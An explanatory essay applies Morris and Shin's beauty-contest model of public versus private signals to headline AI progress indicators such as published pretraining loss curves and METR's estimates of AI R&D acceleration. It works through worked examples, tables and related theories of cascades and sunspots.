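# The social value of public information and overreaction to headline AI progress indicators

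## Public signals, private signals and the AI indicators that make headlines

Research on the social value of public information examines whether a group is better off when someone publishes news that all its members can see, such as an official statistic or a central banker's speech. More information generally helps a person who decides alone, but it may not help a group whose members each want to do roughly what the others do. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that people in such a group respond to published information more than its accuracy justifies, even though each of them reasons correctly. This might matter in artificial intelligence (AI), where a few widely reported numbers serve as signs of how fast the field is advancing, and the developers, governments and investors who read them also watch one another.

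In late November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had plenty of its own evidence about the pace of AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside evaluation group's assessment of part of a February risk report by Anthropic, lists some of the evidence the company had not published: suites of tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use the models. On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, published internal measurements of the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Pachocki conceded that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain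 and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Anthropic now had to decide how far the published figures should change its view, given what it already knew from its internal evidence on the same question. It also had reason to consider how its rivals, its investors and various governments would react, since they had all seen the same chart. Anthropic responded publicly on December 4, when Kaplan (2026) released the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. The case illustrates the kind of choice that the theory describes, but it is not evidence that Anthropic weighed the public and private evidence badly.

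### The vocabulary

The *fundamental*, written θ, is the true state that actors want to respond to. Here it is how fast AI is advancing. A developer would like to know this before deciding how many people to move to safety work, but cannot observe it directly.

A *public signal*, y, is a noisy reading of the fundamental, θ, that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. A *private signal*, x, is a noisy reading that only one actor sees. In symbols, y = θ + η and x = θ + ε, where the errors η and ε average out to zero. OpenAI's loss figures were a private signal on November 21 and a public one the day after. "Private" refers only to who has access, so a developer's internal tests may be better or worse than a published benchmark.

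The basic model assumes that the errors in different people's private signals are independent. Morris and Shin admit that this is too simple, because private signals often draw on the same sources. AI developers' private signals could easily be related too. If every developer's internal tests consist of tasks with clear right answers, all of them will misjudge progress on messier work in the same direction, and their private signals will contain something like a common error that nobody has announced.

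*Precision* is one divided by the variance of a signal's error, so that a higher number means a more accurate signal. The usual letters are α for the public signal and β for the private one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a published score misses the true state of AI by two months in a typical case (a standard deviation of two) and a developer's internal tests miss it by one. The precisions are then 1/4 and 1. If the developer has nothing else to go on and cares only about being right, its best estimate of the fundamental is

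(αy + βx) / (α + β),

which gives the published score one fifth of the weight and the internal tests four fifths. That fifth is what the public signal "deserves". *Overweighting* means letting the public signal move one's action by more than this.

*Common knowledge* is a stronger condition than wide readership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes it from mutual knowledge, where each person knows something but may not know that the others do. Its example is a class in which every student has privately learned that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once one student says it aloud, each knows that the others know, knows that the others know that they know, and so on without end. The students have learned nothing new about the instructor, but they can now rely on one another's knowledge. In the same way, five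 AI companies might each obtain a leaked test result and act on it separately, but if a newspaper published the result, each would know that the other four were looking at it too.

Two further terms describe how one actor's choice depends on what others choose. Actions are *strategic complements* if an actor wants to do more of something when others do more of it. For example, a developer that expects its rivals to release models sooner has a reason to hurry its own. Actions are *strategic substitutes* if an actor wants to do less when others do more. For example, a government that expects other governments to pay for testing a new model may spend less on testing it. These examples are illustrative, not empirical findings. The distinction matters because the overweighting of public signals depends on actions being complements.

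### Keynes's beauty contest

An early version of the model's idea appears in Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), which compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average preferences of all the competitors, so each reader had to guess what the others would guess.

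A player in this game has to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Picking the faces he finds prettiest is a mistake, and so is picking those that most people find prettiest, because the other competitors aren't choosing on that basis either. Keynes calls this kind of anticipation the third degree, and he suspects that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. Economists now use the term *higher-order expectations* for what I expect others to expect, what I expect them to expect of others, and so on.

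Keynes thought that investors who behave this way can be acting sensibly. An investor who believes that an asset's prospective yield justifies a price of 30, but expects the market to value it at 20 in three months, would be unwise to pay 25 for it today. The behaviour arises because investors can sell at any time, and it does not require a gullible public, since professionals can do the same when trading only with each other.

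Keynes's contest has no public signal, but suppose the newspaper prints a critic's six favourites beside the photographs. A competitor who thinks the critic has terrible taste should still take the list seriously, because all the other competitors have read it and know that the rest have too. The list helps predict the average guess even if it is worthless as a guide to beauty. By the same reasoning, an investor with a low opinion of an AI benchmark might buy shares on the day a model sets a record on it.

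Morris and Shin built a milder version of the contest, in which actors want to be close both to one another and to the truth. The *coordination weight*, r, is the share of an actor's aim, from 0 to 1, that is about matching others rather than the fundamental. A fund that plans to sell its AI shares in three months presumably has a high r, and one that plans to hold them for twenty years a low one.

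### A paper about central banks and the media

Morris and Shin had monetary policy and financial news in mind. They prepared the first version of their paper for a conference on the transparency of monetary policy, held in Frankfurt in October 2000. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, issued it that year as a discussion paper on the welfare effects of public information. In a later version, *The CNBC Effect* (2001), named after an American business news channel, Morris and Shin asked whether it is always desirable for governments and central banks to publish economic statistics frequently and promptly.

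The 2002 paper mentions a debate in Japan over whether to publish preliminary figures for national output, which arrive early but contain more error. Australia had moved from monthly to quarterly reporting of its trade balance because officials felt that noise in the monthly numbers made financial markets too volatile. In Britain, some commentators blamed flawed earnings data for unjustifiably tight credit in the spring and summer of 1998. In each case the worry was that a somewhat inaccurate figure does damage out of proportion to its error when everyone watches it. Morris and Shin call public information a "double-edged instrument" because it conveys information about the fundamental and also serves as a focal point.

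The paper does not discuss AI. The closest it comes is a comment on the American downturn of 2001 by the economist Paul Krugman, which Morris and Shin quote near the end. Krugman said that companies investing in equipment and software had begun to copy the hair-trigger behaviour of financial investors. Morris and Shin read this as a possible rise in r outside the stock market, but they do not measure it.

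The model's results also do not automatically carry over to AI, because the structure differs. The model contains a continuum of actors, each too small to affect the average action, while a handful of companies lead AI development and each can shift the average by itself. The model's actors also cannot alter the fundamental, whereas AI developers partly determine how fast AI advances by deciding how hard to push. Any claim that AI developers or governments overweight a public signal for the reason Morris and Shin give is therefore an application of their model rather than one of their findings.

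### The indicators

A *headline indicator* is a single widely reported figure or statement that people take as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. The main types are these:

- A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model gets right.
- A time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually one half.
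- A composite capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, merges many benchmarks into one number.
- Training compute is the amount of calculation that went into training a model.
- Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better.
- An announcement is a statement by a developer or a public agency about where things stand.

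The time horizon shows how a technical measurement turns into a slogan. METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. After METR revised its estimates in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported growth of about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024, and put the tenfold figure in its headline.

Announcements can move opinion without giving any number. In a securities filing in late 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company will count the threshold as met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is the plausible cause. Few readers of the filing could check either condition.

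Much of the best evidence about AI progress stays private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Even an outside inspection leaves most of the private evidence private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers lack most of the material they would need to judge how precise those conclusions are.

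The indicators also measure different things, and their results can conflict. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had a score of 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss does not capture, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The accuracy of each indicator needs separate treatment, but none of them is itself the fundamental.

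### Too much alarm or too little

*Overreaction* here means acting too strongly because a public signal erred upward, and *complacency* means acting too weakly because it erred downward. The METR assessment of Anthropic could produce either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, but the figure people repeat is "twice". A government that rushes through emergency rules because of that figure has overreacted if the true multiple is close to 1.1, and a government that plans calmly for it has been complacent if the true multiple is close to 2.9.

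Within days, the loss chart drew a complaint about alarm from a LessWrong commenter, gw (2026). In *gw's Shortform*, gw argued that information already public largely explains the jump: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once, so the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up. gw treats this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact, but objects that METR's main plot is "clickbaity" and that many people will not read past it. The complaint partly matches the theory. If most of the content was already public, informed readers learned little about the fundamental from the chart, and its main effect may have been to give everyone the same picture to react to.

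The same data could have misled readers in the opposite direction a year earlier. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. If pretraining loss had been the headline figure in 2025, readers could have concluded that AI had stalled while the models were getting much better. Even without such headlines, some people believed that pretraining had hit a ceiling. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures as rare evidence from inside a closed lab against this belief.

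In Morris and Shin's model, the error in the public signal is as likely to fall on one side as the other, so it can cause complacency as easily as alarm. If a hundred actors each follow a private signal with its own independent error, some will do too much and others too little, and their average will be close to the truth. If they all rely on one public figure, they share its error, and it does not average out however many actors there are. The question for AI is whether a benchmark score, a compute figure or an official announcement could lead developers, governments and investors to make the same mistake at the same time, and whether their wish to match one another's actions would make that mistake larger than the signal's inaccuracy alone would.

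## Why well-informed actors give a public signal too much weight

A developer that wanted only to estimate the pace of AI would weight a published figure and its own tests by their precision. In Morris and Shin's model, actors also want to match one another, so they give the public figure more weight than its precision justifies.

### The payoff

Each actor chooses an action, a, which is a number on the same scale as the fundamental. For a developer, θ might be next year's pace of AI progress in points on some capability scale, and a the pace for which it prepares when it hires safety staff or tightens security. Morris and Shin give each actor this payoff:

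payoff = −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(L − L̄)

The first term is the loss from missing the fundamental. It grows with the square of the miss, so missing by two points produces four times the loss of missing by one. In the second term, L is the average squared distance between this actor's action and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L over all actors. The coordination weight, r, determines how much each term counts.

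Subtracting L̄ turns the matching part into a contest in which an actor gains by being closer to the crowd than a typical actor is. One actor's gain is another's loss, which matters for judging whether the group is better off. The subtraction does not affect anyone's choice, because each actor is too small to change L̄.

What remains under the actor's control is (1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − A)², where A is the average action. The actor minimizes this by choosing

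a = (1 − r) × (expected θ) + r × (expected A).

This is its *best response*, the best choice given what it expects the others to do. With r = 0, the actor acts on its own estimate of the fundamental. With r = 3/4, it puts one quarter of the weight on its own estimate and three quarters on its forecast of what the others will do.

The actors need not want to conform. Morris and Shin derive the same equation from the "island economy" of Robert Lucas and Edmund Phelps, where sellers on separate islands have no wish to resemble one another. Each decides how much to supply by comparing the local price with a guess at the average price elsewhere. In this model, r equals b/(b + c), where b measures how strongly supply responds to that price gap and c how strongly demand responds to the local price. By analogy, an AI company could have a high r because its customers and investors compare it with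 its rivals, whether or not its managers want to follow them.

### Solving for the weights

Actors who want to match one another can give a noisy public signal too much weight only if they also have private signals to neglect. If θ were common knowledge, every actor would choose a = θ and both losses would vanish. If the actors had only the noisy public signal, y, each would estimate θ at y, know that the others did the same, and choose y. An actor with no interest in matching would also choose y, so the wish to match would not add to the signal's weight.

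Suppose now that they do. Morris and Shin assume that the errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the actors start with no opinion about θ. Guess that all the other actors put some weight k on their private signals and 1 − k on the public one. Their private errors average out over a large population, so the average action is

A = kθ + (1 − k)y.

Our actor has seen y but has to estimate θ, and its best estimate is (αy + βx)/(α + β). Its forecast of A is therefore k times that estimate plus (1 − k)y. Putting this forecast into the best response and collecting the terms in x gives the weight that the actor should put on its own private signal:

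β(1 − r + rk) / (α + β).

In equilibrium, where no actor would gain by switching to another rule, this weight has to equal k, since everyone faces the same problem. Solving for k gives (1 − r)β / [α + (1 − r)β], and the equilibrium action is

a = [αy + (1 − r)βx] / [α + (1 − r)β].

The formula for actors' choices differs from the formula for the Bayesian estimate, which is the best estimate of θ, only by the factor 1 − r in front of β. Actors therefore behave as if their private signals were less precise than they are. When r = 3/4, they treat a private signal as though it had a quarter of its real precision. The public signal's weight can never exceed 1/(1 − r) times its weight in the Bayesian estimate, or four times when r = 3/4.

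The derivation began by guessing that actors follow a linear rule of this form. Morris and Shin argue that no other equilibrium exists. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, point out that the proof is incomplete because it assumes that a certain term vanishes even when actions are unbounded. Putting limits on the actions fixes this, which is a mild assumption for hiring or spending decisions.

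### A developer with two conflicting readings

If a developer's internal tests are exactly as precise as a published figure (α = β) and r is 3/4, the developer gives the published figure a weight of 0.8, although its precision justifies a weight of 0.5. This value of r keeps the arithmetic simple and does not come from any measurement of AI companies.

Suppose the published figure for the pace of progress is 10 and the developer's own tests give 4. The developer believes the pace is 7 but prepares for 8.8.

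The developer does better to prepare for 8.8 than for 7, its own best estimate of the truth. It expects the other developers' tests to average 7 too, but it knows that they have all seen the public signal of 10, so it expects their average action to be 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 10, or 9.4. Its best action gives a quarter of the weight to 7 and three quarters to 9.4, which comes to 8.8. Preparing for 7 would raise the part of its expected loss that it can control from 1.08 to 4.32.

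If the published figure is instead 4 and the internal tests give 10, the developer again believes the pace is 7. But it expects the others to act on 4.6 on average, so it prepares for 5.2. If the true pace is 7, the developer is complacent in this case and overreacted with the first pair of readings, even though its belief was correct both times.

The gap between belief and action widens as the coordination weight rises:

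| Coordination weight r | Weight on the public signal | Action if public 10, private 4 | Action if public 4, private 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

A less precise public signal can be overweighted by just as much. A published score that is a quarter as precise as the internal tests should get one fifth of the weight, but with r = 3/4 it gets one half. The excess is 0.3, the same as in the example with equal precision. For this r, the excess peaks at one third when the public signal is half as precise as the private one, and it approaches zero as the public signal becomes either worthless or perfect.

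The wish to match others accounts for only part of a shared error. Suppose the true pace is 4 and the published figure is 10. The private errors cancel across actors, so the average action is 8.8, which is 4.8 too high. If every actor had used the Bayesian weights, the average would still have been 7, or 3 too high. So 3 of the 4.8 points arise because everyone reads the same inaccurate figure, and the wish to match adds the other 1.8. To show that Morris and Shin's mechanism contributed to a mistake that AI developers shared, one would therefore have to show that the developers went further than their own evidence warranted.

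The same weights apply when there are only a few actors. If five developers act simultaneously and each aims at the average of the other four, each one's forecast of that average takes the form used above, so the solution is the same. Morris and Shin also worked out a two-player version in which the errors in the private signals are correlated, and they report qualitatively similar effects. If all the developers' internal tests shared a blind spot, each developer's tests would be a better guide to what its rivals had seen, which should somewhat reduce the weight it puts on the published figure.

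Developers choose what to publish, which is harder to fit into the model. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) partly addresses this with a beauty contest in which one agent decides, before seeing its signal, whether to make it public or keep it private. OpenAI, however, had already seen its loss curve when it released it. A company that can look first may publish only what suits it, in which case the errors in public signals may not average to zero, as the basic model requires them to. Readers who understood this would discount the published figure, but the equations above do not include that discount.

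### What others expect others to expect

No developer would start out by giving the published figure a weight of 0.8, but the best response that Angeletos and Pavan write out shows how the weight rises to that level. Suppose every developer starts with the Bayesian weight of 0.5. A developer that knows this and wants to be near the others does best with a weight of about 0.69, because the published figure already influences everyone else's action. If all developers reason this way, the best weight rises to 0.76, then 0.78, then 0.79, and settles at 0.8.

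Higher-order expectations give a second way to understand the extra weight on the public signal, and Morris and Shin regard it as perhaps the more illuminating one. The developer with a published 10 and an internal 4 estimates the pace at 7. The others have all seen the 10, and the developer expects their private tests to average 7, so it expects their estimates to average 8.5. It also expects that the others, on average, will predict an average estimate of 9.25. The next expectation in the sequence is about 9.6, and later ones approach 10. The private signal's weight halves at each step. More generally, its weight in the nth-order expectation is β/(α + β) raised to the power n, which goes to zero as n grows.

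The developer's action is a weighted average of all these numbers. Substituting the best response into itself again and again gives

a = (1 − r) × [first order + r × second order + r² × third order + …].

With r = 3/4, the developer's own estimate of 7 gets a quarter of the weight, the 8.5 gets about 19%, the 9.25 gets about 14%, and so on. The weighted sum is 8.8, as before. The calculation describes the result of a consistent set of best responses, and actors do not have to carry it out consciously.

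Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, explain why private signals lose influence in this way. An investor with a public and a private signal of equal quality should give them equal weight when predicting what an asset will pay. But the public signal is more useful for predicting the average opinion of other investors, because they have seen it too. Averaging their opinions cancels out their private errors but not the error in the public signal, which they all share, so even that error helps to forecast what they will think.

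They also describe the process as a random walk, as if a marker were moving between the truth and the published figure. The marker starts on the truth. Each time we ask what people on average expect, it jumps to the published figure with probability α/(α + β) and then stays there. The chance that it is still on the truth therefore falls with each round.

The estimate a person expects to hold tomorrow must equal the one she holds today, since otherwise she should revise it at once. But when people have different information, the average expectation of the average expectation need not equal the average expectation. If the two were always equal, the developer's 8.5, 9.25 and 9.6 would all be 7, and it would prepare for 7.

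Allen and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Dov Samet that extends the convergence beyond the bell curve to any distribution, provided that the actors share the same starting beliefs. For some distributions, however, a single step can move the expectation away from the public signal before later steps bring it back.

Allen and colleagues also model a market in which no trader explicitly wants to match the others. Traders hold an asset for one period and sell it to the next generation, so today's price depends on the price people expect tomorrow, which in turn depends on the price expected the day after. In a simplified version, where nobody learns anything new and the two kinds of signal are equally precise, a price set three rounds before the asset pays out is a weighted average, with seven eighths of the weight on public information and one eighth on the true value. A fund that plans to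 sell its AI shares in three months is in roughly the same position as these traders.

The public information in that market is the value everyone expected at the outset. Because it gets too much weight, the price responds less than the traders' own average estimate does when the fundamental departs from that expectation. Complacency about AI could arise in the same way. A common starting belief, such as METR's former figure of a doubling every seven months, can act as the public signal even without a new announcement. If it does, actors with good private evidence of a faster pace would be slow to act on it, because each would expect the others to stay near the old number. This application to AI is not a finding of Allen and colleagues.

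### When actors want to differ

The derivation so far concerns strategic complements. When actions are strategic substitutes, the distortion runs the other way. Morris and Shin replace the best response with

a = (expected θ) − ρ × (expected A),

where ρ is a positive number that measures how much an actor cuts back when the others do more. The equilibrium is

a = [1/(1 + ρ)] × [αy + (1 + ρ)βx] / [α + (1 + ρ)β].

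The leading factor 1/(1 + ρ) only reflects that the actors divide the work. The precision of the private signal is now multiplied by a number larger than one, so actors give their own evidence more weight than its precision justifies.

Suppose that many governments each decide how much to spend on testing a new AI model, and that each cuts its spending by one unit for every unit the others spend on average (ρ = 1). The need for testing, θ, is 10 according to a published assessment and 4 according to one government's own experts. The two signals are equally precise, so the government estimates the need at 7. It would spend half of that, 3.5, if it expected the others to spend the same amount. In equilibrium it spends only 3, because it expects the others, who also respond to the high public assessment, to cover more than half of the need. If the two readings were swapped, it would spend 4.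 The published assessment therefore gets a third of the weight, although equal precision would justify half.

Relying more on private evidence can even be the best policy for a group. Morris and Shin cite a problem that Roy Radner posed in 1962, in which two members of a team share a loss that increases with the product of their errors. Errors in the same direction make this loss especially large, so the best joint plan relies less on public information than an individual would. Two laboratories checking the same AI system for the same flaw might face this problem, since the flaw goes undetected only if both miss it.

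Angeletos and Pavan describe the pattern each case would produce in data. Errors in public information move everyone's actions together, while errors in private information spread them apart. Actions therefore swing together around the level the fundamental would justify when they are complements, and spread apart when they are substitutes. A single company may face both cases at once. Its release dates could be complements with its rivals' and its spending on shared safety tools a substitute for theirs. It would then give the same headline number too much weight when setting release dates and too little when deciding how much to spend on safety tools.

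The prediction for substitutes assumes that actors have different evidence and reason correctly from it. When these assumptions fail, people or machines that would do better to spread out may bunch together anyway. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an example. Drivers on a congested network are in a game of substitutes, because a road is worth less the more others choose it, but the AI agents given a common warning stayed off the road that had room. The paper notes that agents built from the same model may all interpret a shared message the same way, which leaves them without the differing private views the theory relies on.

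### Irrational overreaction, cascades and sunspots

Several other theories predict that people will give too much weight to a public signal, or will all make the same mistake. The problem has a different cause in these theories than in Morris and Shin's, so the possible remedies also differ.

In the most familiar theory, people believe the wrong thing. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics*, argue that expectations overreact to news, so that people are too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad. They base the theory on psychology, discipline it with surveys of expectations, and drop the assumption that market participants form rational expectations. In principle, a survey could distinguish this theory from Morris and Shin's. If the developer with a published 10 and an internal 4 were asked what it believes, in confidence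 and with nothing at stake, Morris and Shin's developer would answer 7, even though it prepares for 8.8. A developer that overreacts in the way Bordalo and colleagues describe would give an answer that is already too close to the latest news.

The survey would have to be done carefully, because a forecast can itself be an action. A company that publishes its expected date for an AI milestone may shade it towards its competitors' dates to avoid looking foolish. Its stated belief is then distorted in the same way as its other decisions. The two theories also call for different remedies. Training people to weigh evidence better would help with mistaken beliefs, but it would not help the developer that already believes 7.

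Information cascades involve no irrationality either, but the actors move one after another and learn from earlier choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right more often than not, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. Ann follows her signal, and Bob can infer it from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he does the same. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. When Ann and Bob have both adopted, Carol should adopt too, even if her own signal is unfavourable, because Ann certainly had a favourable signal and Bob probably did, which together outweigh hers. The next person therefore learns nothing from Carol's choice and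 is in the same position as she was, so everybody adopts from then on.

If each signal is right 70% of the time, the crowd in this example has about a one in four chance of settling on the wrong choice. A person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so even a very long line of rational people ends up only slightly more likely to be right than its first member.

In an information cascade, people choose one after another and don't care about matching each other. They copy earlier choices because those choices are evidence about the state of the world, and they give their own private signals no weight. In Morris and Shin's beauty contest model, the actors do want to match each other, but they move simultaneously, see none of each other's choices, and still give their private signals some weight. They also rely heavily on new public evidence, whereas Bikhchandani and colleagues stress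 that a small amount of it can break a cascade, because the people in it are close to indifferent.

AI developers could plausibly do both. If a company shortens its release schedule because three rivals have done so and presumably know something it doesn't, it is in a cascade or close to one. If it does so because a published score makes it expect its rivals to hurry, and it can't risk being last, it is in a beauty contest. The two would look much alike from outside. The order of events helps somewhat in telling them apart, because a cascade requires that somebody moved first and that the others could see it.

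In economics, sunspots are signals that contain no information about the fundamental. The term comes from the nineteenth-century economist William Jevons, who believed that real sunspots affected harvests and so did carry information. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, studied whether an irrelevant signal can sway an economy of rational people because each expects the others to respond to it. They proved that it can in an economy of overlapping generations, where people can trade only while they are alive, but not in a static economy with complete markets, where people can trade in advance against every contingency.

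Morris and Shin took from this literature the idea that a public signal can coordinate people, but objected that it leaves out the information that real announcements contain. Sunspots have no effect in their own equilibrium. When α is zero, the weight on y is also zero, because an actor who cares at all about the fundamental will not follow a figure that everyone knows to be meaningless. Actors also give little weight to a nearly uninformative figure. If it has one hundredth of the precision of the private signals and r = 3/4, they give it a weight of about 4%, although its precision justifies only about 1%.

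The critic's list in Keynes's newspaper contest can matter even if the critic has no taste, but only because the competitors care about nothing except one another's choices. This is the case r = 1, which Morris and Shin exclude, and in which people can coordinate on anything conspicuous enough. So if share prices moved in response to an AI benchmark that all the experts considered meaningless, overweighting in Morris and Shin's sense would not explain it. The explanation would have to involve investors who had no interest in the fundamental at all, or who thought better of the benchmark than the experts did.

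## When more public information does harm, and how often

A group whose members give a public signal too much weight may still be better off with the signal than without it. Morris and Shin measure the group's welfare by its members' average payoff. The matching terms cancel out of that average because one actor's gain is another's loss. After rescaling, this leaves the average squared distance between the actions and the fundamental. A group therefore does well when its members act close to the fundamental, and acting alike does not in itself improve the result. Economists dispute whether this is the right measure, but participants in the debate described here mostly assume it.

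People who argue about the result often run together three questions:

- Does overweighting cost the group anything, compared with the best possible use of the same signals?
- Would a slightly more precise public signal leave the group worse off?
- Would the group do better with no public signal at all?

In the model, overweighting the public signal always reduces welfare. Making the signal slightly more precise does harm only under narrow conditions, but publishing nothing is better than publishing the signal under a considerably wider set. The first set of conditions would matter to the makers of an AI benchmark when they decide whether to pay for a larger test, and the second when they decide whether to publish.

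### The expected loss

Each actor's equilibrium action misses the fundamental by a mixture of the public error and its own private error. The errors are independent, so their contributions to the expected squared miss simply add up. Expected welfare is minus that sum:

−[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

Without the minus sign, this is the expected loss. If all actors used the Bayesian weights instead, the loss would be 1/(α + β). With r = 3/4 and β = 1, the numbers are as follows:

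| Precision of the public signal, α | Weight it gets | Weight it deserves | Loss | Loss with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The loss is highest at α = 1/8. There the public signal's error has a variance of 8, and actors give the signal a weight of one third when its precision justifies only one ninth. The public error adds (1/3)² × 8, or 0.89, to the loss, and the private error adds (2/3)² × 1, or 0.44, for a total of 1.33. Without a public signal, actors would rely on their private signals alone, and the loss would be 1.

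The last two columns differ in every row except the first. The gap is r²αβ divided by (α + β)[α + β(1 − r)]², which is positive whenever actors care about matching and both signals carry some information. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, use the ideal weights as their benchmark and show that more precision in either signal then always helps. So more public information can hurt this group only if its members give it a weight other than the ideal one.

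A slight rise in α has two effects. It shrinks the public error, which reduces the loss at any given weight. It also leads actors to shift still more weight onto a signal that already has too much. The harm from the second effect, relative to the benefit from the first, is

2r(1 − r)β / [α + (1 − r)β].

When the public signal is almost worthless this ratio is close to 2r, so extra precision can do harm only if r is above 1/2. As α rises the ratio falls, and it reaches one at the threshold that Morris and Shin derived. More precision lowers welfare if and only if

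α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

For r = 3/4 the threshold is 1/8, which is why the loss in the table peaks there.

Without a public signal, the loss is 1/β. Publishing one lowers the loss only if α exceeds (2r − 1)β, which is half of β when r = 3/4. At that value of r, if α/β is between one eighth and one half, the group would be better off without the signal but still gains from every improvement in it. In the earlier example of a published AI score that misses by two months and internal tests that miss by one, α/β is 1/4. With r = 3/4, the loss is 1.25 with the score and 1 without it, so developers would be closer to the truth if the score had not been published, although a better version would still help them.

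Morris and Shin concluded that officials who can choose any level of precision up to some limit tend to do best by publishing either nothing or the most precise information they can. The precision needed to justify publishing also rises with β, so officials need better information when their audience is already well informed. Their rule of thumb was that officials with such an audience should publish no further information unless they are confident that it is very precise.

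Walsh (2013) found a similar difference between the effects of better information and more disclosure in another model of central banking. In one regime the public sees only the bank's policy instrument, and in the other the bank also publishes its outlook. Within either regime, better central bank information always raises welfare, but moving from the first regime to the second can raise or lower it.

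### Svensson's critique

Many readers took the 2002 paper as a warning against openness. *The Economist* covered it in July 2004 under the headline "It's Not Always Good to Talk". Svensson (2006) replied in a comment that the paper "Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con". Other critics had changed the model to get a result more favorable to transparency, but Svensson used the original model and asked how often its condition for harm would hold.

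More precise public information does harm only if actors care more about matching one another than about matching the fundamental (r > 1/2). Even then, (2r − 1)(1 − r) is at most 1/8, at r = 3/4, so the public error must have more than eight times the variance of the private one. If r is 5/8 or 7/8, it must have more than ten and two thirds times the variance. Svensson also complained that the chart in the original paper drew the boundary of the harmful region too flat, making the region look far bigger than it is.

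Morris and Shin's *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (2002) reaches a similar conclusion using a version of the model in which the state is either 0 or 1 and each signal is either right or wrong. In this version, a more reliable public signal can do harm only if private signals are right at least 97.1% of the time. The harm is also small. If private signals are right 98% of the time and r = 3/4, the worst possible public signal is right about 78% of the time, and it raises the loss by little more than 1% compared with a public signal no more accurate than a coin toss.

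The factor of eight is a ratio of variances, so the public signal's typical error needs to be only about 2.8 times that of a private signal. At r = 3/4, the condition would be met if a published AI score were typically off by three months and the developers reading it had tests of their own that were typically off by one.

The factor of eight also applies only to small improvements. The hurdle for publishing at all behaves differently as r rises:

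| Coordination weight r | More precision hurts if α/β is below | Silence is better if α/β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

When actors care almost entirely about matching one another's actions, making the public signal more precise nearly always helps, but the signal must be nearly as precise as a private one to be better than no public signal at all.

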